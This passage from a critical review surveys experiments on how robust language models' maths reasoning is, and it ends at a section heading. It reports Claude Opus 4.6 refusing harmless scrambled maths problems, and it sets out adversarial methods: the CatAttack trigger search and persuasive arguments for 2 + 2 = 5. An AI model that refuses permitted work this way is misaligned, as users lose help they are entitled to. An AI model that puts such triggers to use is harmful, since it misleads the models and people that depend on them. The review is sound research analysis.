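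Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They often saw models treat the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. To see whether examples would help, they preceded the test problem with eight solved versions of it that lacked the added statement, so a model only had to repeat the same steps with new numbers. In another test, the eight examples were other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the added statement. Neither kind of example restored the scores of the models that they examined most closely, and Phi-3's score fell slightly with the second kind.

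GSM-Symbolic concludes that the weakness lies too deep for examples to fix. However, examples did help some models that did worse on ordinary problems. These models did much better on GSM-NoOp after seeing solved versions of the same problem. The paper calls this notable but doesn't explain it.

### Whether the added statement is really irrelevant

In another GSM-NoOp problem, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and a customer buys ten of each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, *if* the customer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins?

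The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini removed the donated items first and answered $63 − $24 = $39. The intended answer is better, but the "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question. A reader who assumes that every condition matters, as school exams encourage people to do, could easily answer $39.

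Other wrong answers don't fit any sensible reading of the problem. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The problem asks what he should pay now, assuming that, because of inflation, prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Subtracting would be wrong even if the listed prices were last year's, because today's total would then be higher than $291.

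Some of the failures on GSM-NoOp are therefore debatable, and the paper doesn't report how many. The debatable ones matter most for the strongest models, because they make the fewest errors. If ten of o1-preview's 15 lost points came from problems like the one about donated bread, the result would be much less interesting.

### Distractors with and without numbers

The detail about five small kiwis fits the story and contains a number, and either feature could have misled the models. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, separated the two by inserting sentences unrelated to the problem. Some were factual statements without numbers, chosen from a list of 20 that GPT-4 helped write. Others contained numbers and came from different GSM8K problems. For a problem about Josh, who buys and repairs a house, one version adds that he keeps running for exercise,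 and the other that he runs 60 metres each sprint.

They inserted one, two or three sentences, then as many as the problem contained, and then twice as many. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent for six of their 13 models.

| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, numbers | Twice the problem's length, no numbers | Twice the problem's length, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
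| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

Adding a sentence with numbers lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 0.1 points for a sentence without numbers. This is good evidence that the numbers cause most of the harm, at least in that model. In the small Gemma and DeepSeek models, sentences without numbers also lowered accuracy a lot. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, lost only 3.5 points when the most numbers were added, although its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 6.1%.

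The strong models were somewhat more vulnerable on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME problems, o3's score fell from 88.7% to 80.7% with the most number sentences added, and to 84.7% with the most plain sentences added. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/150, which fits five runs of the 30 problems, so an eight-point drop would mean 12 fewer correct answers out of 150.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, o3 was asked how many unmanned ruined castles Scotland has, given that it has 220 castles, 40% of them are ruins and half of the ruins are unmanned. Two irrelevant sentences followed the question. One described an offer from Cozy Homes, with $1,100 in advance and nine instalments of $250. In the other, Nick, Richard, Jason and DJ each had paintball guns. o3 correctly found 44 castles, then calculated that the Cozy Homes offer costs $3,350 and that the four friends have four guns.

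This is odd, but hardly a failure to do mathematics. The stray sentences come after the question, so the prompt looks a bit like three tasks, and o3 worked on all three. A marking program that took the last number in such a reply as the answer would reject the reply even though it contained the right answer.

Sun and colleagues suspect that o3 was recalling the problem that the Cozy Homes sentence came from, because $3,350 is an intermediate result in that problem. But o3 could have reached that number without recalling the problem, since adding the advance payment to the nine instalments is the obvious thing to do with that sentence. Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from each GSM8K problem and found that models still gave the official answer to 20% to 37% of them. Leaked test data could explain this, but so could guessing, since a story about buying and repairing a house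 is very likely to end by asking about the profit. A control with newly written problems would have shown how often guessing gives the right answer.

There are other reasons for caution about the small drops. A sentence from another problem can accidentally change the answer. If a problem about Josh's profit gains the sentence "He spends $40 on lunch", subtracting $40 is reasonable. o3's score fell by about one problem in 60 after one number sentence was added, so a few such accidents would matter. The scores are also surprisingly smooth. Sun and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, yet in the 34 series of scores they report, no score rises as sentences are added. On AIME, where one answer in 150 moves the score by 0.7 points, chance alone should have produced a few rises.

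### How CatAttack searches for harmful text

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the distractors without knowing which would work. An adversarial search tries one piece of text after another and keeps whatever makes a model fail. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search, called CatAttack. It looks for triggers, short pieces of text that would mislead a reasoning model when added to any mathematics problem. Querying a reasoning model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so the search used a cheaper model as a proxy.

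In the version of March 2025, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers sampled 2,000 problems from several collections and discarded the 382 that the proxy, DeepSeek V3, already got wrong. This left 1,618.
2. An attacker model, GPT-4o, received a problem, its correct answer and a record of earlier failed attempts. It added text before or after the problem, then criticized its own version to check that the problem still meant the same.
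3. DeepSeek V3 answered the padded problem.
4. A judge model compared this answer with the official one. If they matched, the attacker tried again, up to 20 times.
5. The researchers gave the padded problems that had fooled V3 to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same company.

The search led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 of the 1,618 problems (35%). R1 also appeared to answer 114 of those (20%) incorrectly. A manual check of these 114 found that only about 60% still had their original meaning after padding, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of that group. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures out of the 1,618 problems.

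With up to 20 attempts per problem, a model that answers with some randomness might reach the 35% rate even if the added text were harmless. If each attempt had an independent 2.1% chance of a wrong answer, 20 attempts would produce at least one wrong answer 35% of the time, because 1 − 0.979²⁰ ≈ 0.35. So the first stage doesn't show that the added text caused the wrong answers it found.

Rajeev and colleagues picked three of the remaining triggers, none of which depended on a particular problem. One is advice to always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. Another is the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives. The third is a hint, phrased as a question, that the answer could be around 175.

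A trigger that is irrelevant to most problems can still seem relevant to one, as an example with the savings advice shows. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn back the cost. Her monthly revenue is therefore $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625. She would need that revenue if she saved 20% of her monthly profit and used the rest to recover the cost, since $2,500 / 0.8 + $1,500 = $4,625. V3 seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem, an understandable mistake when the problem is about a shop's earnings.

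The example for the hint has a different flaw. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper lists V3's answer for Bob's weight as 171.43 without the hint and 160 with it. But 160 is correct, since Jim then weighs 40 pounds and 160 − 120 = 40, a quarter of 160. Either the paper's table or the official answer is wrong. If the official answer is wrong, the search counted a correct answer as a success.

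### How much the triggers raised error rates

For the main test, Rajeev and colleagues randomly drew 225 new problems from nine sources, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad questions, and added each of the three triggers to them. Because the triggers were fixed and the problems were new, the results depend much less on chance successes during the search.

| Model | Error rate without triggers (%) | Error rate with any of the three triggers (%) |
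|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (a smaller model trained on R1's outputs) | 2.8 | 8.0 |

The paper's abstract calls this a "greater than 300% increase" in the likelihood of a wrong answer. A rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is a tripling, which is an increase of 200%, or three percentage points. (The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* correctly reported that error rates tripled.) R1 still solved more than 95% of the problems. In a set of 225 problems, the rise is from about three wrong answers to about ten.

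Even the tripling probably overstates the triggers' effect. The combined figure counts a problem as a failure if *any* of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of an error each time it answers, three attempts without any trigger would include at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%. Both figures are very close to the reported results.

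This doesn't prove that the triggers had no effect. Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so three plain attempts would probably produce fewer failures than the calculation suggests. The fairest figures in the paper are those for single triggers. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the hint doubled it. The factor for the cat fact was 1.0, meaning no change, assuming that the paper's table lists the triggers in the same order as its text. For the smaller model it was 1.24. Neither figure matches the abstract's claim that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error.

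According to Weights & Biases' July 2025 summary, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a later version of the work used 1,000 GSM8K problems and found models up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. The summary gives no absolute error rates, so this increase can't be converted into a number of wrong answers. The researchers also tested whether models could be protected. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements lowered the error rate but did not fix the problem, and extra training on the triggers did not protect models against new ones.

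The triggers also made replies longer. Rajeev and colleagues counted how many replies to problems with triggers exceeded a multiple of the original reply's length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long (%) | Over twice as long (%) | Over four times as long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

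For the two OpenAI models, the March version reports only reply lengths, not error rates. The table also lacks a baseline. A reasoning model's replies vary in length from run to run, so some replies to the unchanged problem would also have been twice as long as the first.

One geometry problem asks for the length of a triangle's side, which is 61. R1 solved it in 2,346 tokens without a hint, but wrote 16,420 tokens when a hint suggested a number around 175. It misapplied a theorem, found that its result led to contradictions, and then answered 175 because of the hint. R1's own working did not support this answer, so the error is also a failure of coherence.

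### Arguments that 2 + 2 = 5

The hint about 175 only suggests a wrong answer. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) took the more aggressive approach of arguing for one in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, using additions that a six-year-old could do. This is an early and unusually clear case of adversarial mathematical framing, because the problems are easy and the right answers are not in doubt.

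The team, from Google DeepMind, had one model write the attacks against another. They gave the attacking model a text that began with the problem 2 + 2 = Z and ended with "Thus, 2 + 2 = 5", and the model had to fill the gap with an argument that drew creatively on science, mathematics, literature and logic. They then gave the target model this argument and had it complete "2 + 2 =". If the target answered 5, they kept the argument. Otherwise they generated another.

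Even bad arguments worked. One had three steps: 2 + 2 = 4, 4 = 5, and therefore Z = 5.

Freeman and colleagues found successful attacks on every model they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Larger versions of PaLM 2 did not appear more robust than smaller ones. Steering a model to a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer, and large errors were usually easier to induce than small ones. Arguments written by GPT-4 were the most effective against all the models, and the Claude models were the most resistant.

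In another attack, the researchers repeatedly added the line "Z = 10" after the problem 2 + 2 = Z. Without special training, a PaLM 2 model favoured 10 almost at once. Completing "Z =" with 10 is more defensible than completing "2 + 2 =" with 5, because the prompt gives that value for Z. The researchers relate this weakness to sycophancy, models' tendency to repeat a user's confident false statements.

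The researchers tried two defences. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to further train a PaLM 2 model, penalizing it for wrong answers to the attacks. After this training, the model favoured the correct answer until the prompt contained thousands of copies of "Z = 10". The training also weakened all but one of the attacks that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of the training data. The exception was an attack in the style of a philosophical argument. But training for too long damaged other abilities, and after about 1,000 steps the model became much worse at copying digits and equations.

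The second defence left the target model unchanged and had a larger model revise its answers. The larger model followed a short list of rules, which the team called a constitution. Two of the rules were to ignore confusing details and to trust existing knowledge over details that contradict it. With this defence, a PaLM 2 model without special training performed almost as well as the specially trained one, but every answer required running a second model. The specially trained model did worse when the team added the reviser, and they could not explain why. Neither defence made a model fully robust.

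### Average-case and worst-case evidence

An average-case experiment estimates how often a model fails across many problems and many ordinary pieces of added text. A worst-case search looks for the added text that makes the model most likely to fail. The two error rates can differ widely for the same model. Suppose that a model answers a problem correctly when given any of 999 added sentences but always fails when given one other. Its average error rate over the 1,000 sentences is 0.1%, and its worst-case error rate is 100%.

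The adversarial arithmetic experiments are worst-case evidence. They show that some arguments can make a model add wrongly, but users who sincerely ask for 2 + 2 don't include an argument that the answer is 5. CatAttack's main test is only partly worst-case, because a search chose the trigger sentences but the 225 problems came from a random sample. It estimates how often R1 fails when somebody deliberately adds one of these triggers. GSM-NoOp is also partly worst-case, because people wrote its statements to look relevant.

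Sun and colleagues' random sentences come closest to an average case, although people rarely paste lines from one exam problem into another. None of the distractors in these experiments come from users' real questions. To find out how often distractors matter in everyday use, a researcher could collect such questions, remove the irrelevant details from a copy of each and compare the answers to the two versions.

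Worst-case evidence matters more when a model reads text that strangers can edit, such as web pages or emails. Rajeev and colleagues note that a trigger that works on any problem can spread widely. But by their figures, an attacker using one against R1 could expect only a couple of extra wrong answers per hundred problems. Making the model write longer answers, which raises its owner's costs, might be a more practical attack.

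None of these papers reports a human baseline, which would help with both kinds of evidence. Rajeev and colleagues claim that people ignore the triggers when told to solve the problem. This seems likely for the fact about cats, less obvious for the hint about 175, and even less obvious for the donated bread in GSM-NoOp.

The newest models in these four papers are o3 and the Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025. Golsefid's graded test appeared in August 2026, but its four models are no newer than these. Distractors hurt the strong 2025 models far less than the small open-weight models. It is reasonable to expect that they would hurt the frontier models of 2026 even less, but this is a guess until someone tests those models on the same padded problems.

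## Experiments that reorder, scramble or encode the problem text

A model has to decode scrambled text before it can start on the mathematics, whereas a distractor leaves the original problem readable. The most systematic test of this kind is the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, which Golikov and colleagues published in April 2026. They applied 13 reversible transformations to AIME problems and gave the transformed problems to eight models, including three frontier models of early 2026. Other researchers have made milder changes, such as misspelling a few words or moving a sentence.

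### The 13 transformations

The transformations fall into four groups. The table applies one from each group to the sentence *Mira sells 15 candles*.

| Group | Transformation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | Put words inside meaningless wrappers and define each wrapper in the prompt | Mira 3(sells) 15 2(candles), where "3(sells)" means "sells" and "2(candles)" means "candles" |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternate the words with those of a second problem | Mira Tomas sells buys 15 nine candles melons |
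| Reversed text | Reverse the letters of each word | ariM slles 51 seldnac |
| Text on a grid | Write down the first column, up the second, down the third and so on (the "vertical snake") | Shown below, with dots for spaces |

```
Mse15dl
i.l..ne
ralscas
```

The substitution group also includes replacing words with their opposites, with definitions provided, and inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Two problems can also alternate line by line or character by character, and the model must solve only one. The reversal group includes reversing the order of words or sentences. The other grids arrange the text in a horizontal snake, in a zigzag called the rail fence cipher, or around the edge of a rectangle.

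The researchers prompted the model to undo the transformation before solving the problem. Reversing a formula can put a backslash directly before the letter b, which some software treats as a command to delete the previous character. They added spaces to prevent this, and made the same edits to the untransformed problems to keep the comparison fair.

### Results by model

The paper has two versions with somewhat different figures. One uses only the 2024 AIME, and the other adds the 2025 exams. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the perturbations for five of the eight models.

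| Model | Version with AIME 2024 only (%) | Version with AIME 2024 and 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7 | 52 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47 | 47 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 55 | 53 |

These percentages are probably relative to each model's normal score. The losses reported in the abstract go up to 100%, and only a model that started with a perfect score could lose 100 percentage points.

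The substituted words caused relatively little trouble for any of the models. The open-weight models did worst when a transformation broke words into separate letters. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B solved no problems when the letters of two problems alternated or the text was in the rail fence cipher.

The two snakes make a useful comparison because they contain the same characters and have equally simple rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the problems in the horizontal snake and 65% in the vertical one. Qwen3-30B solved 16% and about 1%. This is the candle sentence as a horizontal snake, in which every second line runs backwards:

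```
Mira.se
.51.sll
candles
```

"Mira" and "candles" are still readable here, while the vertical snake leaves no word intact. A model also receives tokens rather than letters, so to read down a column it has to work out which letters each token contains and then pick one from each row. Golikov and colleagues attribute the gap to training on text that runs from left to right in a single line, which is plausible. People would probably read the vertical version more slowly too, but the researchers didn't test this.

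### Claude's refusals

Claude Opus 4.6's large loss came mainly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues conjecture that safety filters blocked the scrambled prompts. A filter might do this because people have also used encoded text to disguise harmful requests, but the researchers did not test the conjecture. They could have checked whether Claude still refused when the encoded text was harmless and contained no mathematics, or when the prompt explained that the text came from a reasoning test. The paper nevertheless calls the refusals an unintended consequence of "current alignment strategies", which is too broad because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have safety training and did well on the test.

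Claude's accuracy on only the prompts it agreed to answer would measure its reasoning better than the 52% does, although those prompts may have used the easier transformations.

### Whether the models failed to decode or failed to reason

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is "overfit to standard textual formatting". They scored only the final answer, which isn't enough to establish this. A model that misreads one number and then reasons correctly gets the same zero as a model that recovers the text and reasons badly.

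Even a low rate of copying errors could greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a problem is 400 characters long and a model recovers each character correctly 99.9% of the time. The chance that it recovers the whole text is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. At 99% per character, the chance is below 2%. Many errors would be harmless, since a model can still understand "postive integer", but a wrong digit usually changes the answer. This would explain why the models could handle substituted words but did far worse when they had to work with single letters.

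The researchers could have settled the matter by asking each model to write out the recovered problem and comparing it with the original. They already had scripts that reverse every transformation. Instead, they tried to separate the two causes by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt, which doesn't show how often a model misread scrambled text. The findings also have a practical limit, since a model that can run code could undo any of the transformations with a short program.

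The limit of 32,000 tokens per answer adds to the uncertainty, because the model had to both decode and solve the problem within it. Nemotron-7B solved none of the rectangle problems, and its answers averaged 27,000 tokens, close enough to the limit that many were probably cut off. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so the limit is a less likely explanation for its 1%. The paper describes both cases as unproductive loops, which would be coherence failures. But its evidence for this is the average lengths, and a long answer could also be slow, orderly decoding.

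The problems are also public, and all eight models came out in 2025 or 2026, so their training data may have included the 2024 exam with its answers. If so, a model might recognize a famous problem after decoding half of it and recall the answer, which would hide a failure. Or it might recall the answer only from the familiar wording, which would inflate its normal score and make the loss look larger. New problems would avoid both effects.

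These doubts have little effect on the result for GPT-5.4, which lost only 3% to 7% even though it had to decode the text, solve an AIME problem and stay within the limit.

### Misspellings

Ordinary typing errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more than a rail fence cipher did. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten, either replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent characters. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The figures for the OpenAI models come from only 100 problems.

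| Model | Original (%) | Neighbouring key (%) | Swapped characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 96 | 87 | 73 |

In another test, they inserted filler such as "um" and "you know", which had almost no effect on the open-weight models.

A model that can read text written in a zigzag can probably read "porblem" too, so a more likely explanation is that some of the errors changed the problem. For example, swapping the digits in "Mira sells 15 candles" gives "Mira sells 51 candles", which also makes sense. A model that answers the new problem correctly is marked wrong, because the official answer still assumes 15. Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the meaning, but changing a number does not preserve it.

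Their own analysis supports this explanation. They looked at problems that four open-weight models had solved in the original form. After character swaps, the models got 77% of these wrong if the swap had changed a number and 33% if it hadn't. Misspelled words clearly lowered accuracy too, at least for small models.

There is no such breakdown for GPT-5.4, but a rough calculation is possible. If a problem contains three numbers with at least two digits, and each has a 10% chance of being changed, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. That alone could account for a drop of 23 points, but it would not explain why GPT-5.4 lost more points with reasoning on than off. Zhu and colleagues think that a longer chain of thought carries early reading errors further. On GSM8K, the two drops differ by eight problems out of 100, which could easily be chance, although the average drop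 over their four test sets is also larger with reasoning on.

A spell-checker did not reliably help. With Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 13% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors and made the results for swapped characters worse. No spell-checker can tell that 51 should be 15. Text in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark looks far worse, but a reader can use the rule to recover every character. For a strong model, losing information seems to matter more than odd formatting.

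### The order of the facts

Reordering whole sentences removes no information and requires no decoding. The candle problem could read: *Mira sells 15 candles. She had packed 6 boxes with 8 candles each. How many candles are left?* Solving it now requires using the second sentence before the first. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that models' performance fell by more than 30% when premises were not in the order they are used in the reasoning.

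Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, first noticed a similar effect in Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows tell the computer to read the code leftwards or rightwards. GPT-4o was best at predicting the output of tiny programs that ran from left to right throughout, and much worse when a program started at the right-hand end.

The researchers then tested mathematics problems whose facts were not already in the order the official solution used them. GPT-4o listed the facts in the solution's order. In a separate step, without seeing the solution, it rewrote the problem to follow that list. It also wrote a version that followed the list in reverse. The models attempted each version up to 15 times, and the researchers counted how often at least one attempt was right and how often most were.

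Putting the facts in order of use improved both measures for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and MATH, and for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME. The harm from reversing the order was smaller than this improvement, and in two cases the reversed problems had slightly better results than the originals. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to get at least one right answer on ordered problems, but the share of problems with mostly right answers hardly changed.

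The fairest comparison is between the ordered and reversed versions, because GPT-4o rewrote both. Rewriting might make a problem clearer whatever its order, so comparisons with the original text could exaggerate the benefit of good order and hide some of the harm of bad order. The ordered version also presents the facts in the order of the official solution, which gives the model a hint about how to begin. That hint could be valuable on an AIME problem, where finding the right approach is much of the work, so the gain may not reflect a weakness in reading.

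Zhou and colleagues explain the effect by a tendency to mention facts in the order in which the prompt gives them. To measure this, they gave 12 models nonsense problems full of invented words. They compared the sequence of those words in the prompt with the sequence in the reply:

flexibility = (edit distance between the two sequences) / (length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. A reply that mentions every word once in the original order scores 0. Models with higher scores tended to rank better on a public leaderboard, with a correlation of −0.87 between score and coding rank and −0.85 for mathematics. (The correlations are negative because the best model has rank 1.)

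However, this score also rises when a model merely repeats itself. If the prompt contains the words A, B and C, and the reply lists them in that order five times, the edit distance is 12 and the longer sequence has 15 words, so the score is 0.8 even though the reply never changed the order. A Qwen reasoning model had the highest score, 0.788. Reasoning models write long replies that return to the same facts, so the correlation may partly show that models that write more also rank higher.

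Attempts to remove the effect had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 1,000 problems with badly ordered facts. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 38.9% to 44.4%, Mixtral-8x7B fell from 29.6% to 20.4%, and Gemma-3 stayed at 59.3%. These scores are consistent with a test of only 54 problems, in which case Llama's gain would be three problems. Asking the models to reorder the facts before solving did not help consistently either. Training on several equivalent orders of the same premises may work better. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which such training improved reasoning.

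Even reordering can distort a problem's meaning, especially in languages where word order interacts with grammar. *Lost in Reordering* (2026), which tests Hindi and Malayalam word problems, graded its rewrites. The middle grade, "Good", covers rewrites that are slightly distorted in meaning but still solvable. If such rewrites stay in a test, the distortion may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

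### Difficult sentence structure

A problem can also be hard to read because of its grammar. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, measured this with a score based on Dependency Locality Theory, a theory of why people find some sentences harder to process than others. The score combines three costs:

- **Discourse cost** counts the new nouns, names, numbers and verbs. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has five.
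- **Integration cost** counts how many of these stand between a word and the word it depends on. Between "brushes" and "horses" there is one, the number 12.
- **Storage cost** counts the grammatical expectations still open at a given word. After "Melissa", the reader is waiting for a verb.

For a whole question, the formula is:

score = (total integration / total discourse) + (peak storage / length) + total discourse

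For all five models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the GSM8K questions they got wrong had average scores 2.8 to 5.2 points higher than those they got right. This may show only that models fail more often on longer problems, which tend to need more steps. Williamson and colleagues call the score independent of length, but its last term is a count that grows with every new noun or number. That count probably makes up most of the total, since the average scores were between 22 and 29.

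The rewriting experiment is better evidence, because it changes the wording of the same problem. For each question that a model got wrong, the researchers found a grammatically similar question that it had got right. Llama-3-8B then rewrote the first question to match the structure of the second, and the original model tried the rewritten version.

| Model | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | Share of failures recovered (%) |
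|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 15 |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 28 |

Simpler wording thus restored some of the lost accuracy, but at least two-thirds of each model's failures remained.

The method also accounts for part of the gains, because the researchers rewrote only the failed questions, so accuracy could not fall. Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 problems, and a pointless rewording would fix eight wrong answers and spoil eight right ones. Rewording every problem would leave its accuracy at 75%, but rewording only the failures would raise its measured accuracy to 83%. Llama-3-8B's scores rose by about this much, from 75.4% to 83.3%. The GSM-Symbolic variants showed that small models do change their answers this readily.

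Llama-3-8B's rewrites may also have helped the weaker models by making explicit a relationship that those models would have missed. Llama-3-8B solved twice as many problems as Gemma-7B and three times as many as Granite-7B. Williamson and colleagues checked ten rewrites by hand and found that all ten kept the original meaning. But the ten were not a random sample, because the models had answered all of them correctly after rewriting, while still getting most rewritten questions wrong. A fairer experiment would rewrite every question, including those the model had already solved, and compare the simplified versions with rewrites that were as complicated as the originals.

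## Experiments with redefined symbols, altered problems and problems that have no answer

To test whether a model solves the problem in the prompt or a familiar one that resembles it, researchers give a symbol a new meaning, change a condition that the usual solution needs, or ask a question that has no answer. A model that solves every problem in the usual way will go wrong on these.

These tests are harder to score than word problems with new names, because the best reply sometimes follows a strange instruction exactly and sometimes objects to it. For a few test items, which reply is best depends only on what the researchers intended.

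### Symbols with a new meaning

An early test of redefinition came from a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners they chose from 99 submissions. One winner, Redefine, has 1,244 questions that give a common symbol a new meaning. For example, if π is redefined as 462, its first digit is 4, but a model that uses the ordinary meaning answers 3. Human contractors checked a sample of at least 50 questions and agreed with the official answer every time.

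Larger models tended to do worse. McKenzie and colleagues think this happened because the prompt conflicted with the training text, and larger models relied more heavily on what they had learned in training. But their method only compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, so the models could not work through a problem before answering. Most of the models also had not been trained to follow instructions. Even under these conditions, performance on several of the winning tasks fell with size at first and then recovered in Google's largest PaLM models.

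Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of a whole task instead of one symbol. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 38 and 25 in base 9:

- Add the last digits. 8 + 5 is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so write 4 and carry 1.
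- Add the first digits and the carry. 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 64.

In base 9, 38 + 25 is 64. In ordinary numbers, this is 35 + 23 = 58, and 58 is six nines and four. A model that ignores the base answers 63. The mistake doesn't show in sums such as 23 + 14, which is 37 in both bases.

A model might fail only because it didn't understand the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked models which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18 because 9 isn't a digit. A model that answers 20 but gets the sum wrong has understood the base but can't add in it.

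Addition was one of 11 tasks. In others, the models had to use an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse under the changed rules, though the models usually did better than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. Their conclusion is fair, but the same could be true of many people. Someone who can count in base 9 will probably still add more slowly and make more mistakes in it than in base 10, because they have had less practice.

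Both of these experiments are now dated. By 2026, strong models could follow most simple redefinitions, and the open question was how often they failed to. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave 30 short prompts about logic and digital circuits to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The term "semantic override" comes from this study.

In the prompts, a letter is true (1) or false (0), A + B means "A or B", AB means "A and B", and A′ means "not A". In one prompt, the models had to simplify AB + A′B with AB redefined as A + B.

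- With the usual meaning, the expression simplifies to B, because it is true whenever B is true, whatever A is.
- With the new meaning, it becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B). This is always 1, because either A or A′ is true.

Claude applied the new definition. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B.

Claude's override is more debatable. One prompt stated that a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate outputs 0 only in that case. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard behaviour, which Thota and colleagues counted as an error. But when another of their prompts presented a "Reverse Absorption Law", A + AB = B, they wanted the models to reject it because no such law exists. A false sentence about a familiar object could be a new definition or a mistake, and a careful person might not know which without a phrase such as "for this question only".

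The test is far too small to show how often overrides happen. The reported percentages are consistent with seven redefinition prompts, of which Claude and ChatGPT each failed one and Gemini failed two. Each model answered each prompt only once, and one failure in seven is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 58%. The results are also inconsistent. Gemini's overall score of 80% means six errors, but the list of failures marks eight of its answers wrong. Thota and colleagues write that all three models did worst on redefinitions, but their figures show that two models did equally badly on another category and the third did slightly worse on another. Most of the study's evidence is weak, but the AB example is solid evidence that semantic overrides still occurred in strong models in early 2026.

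### One changed condition

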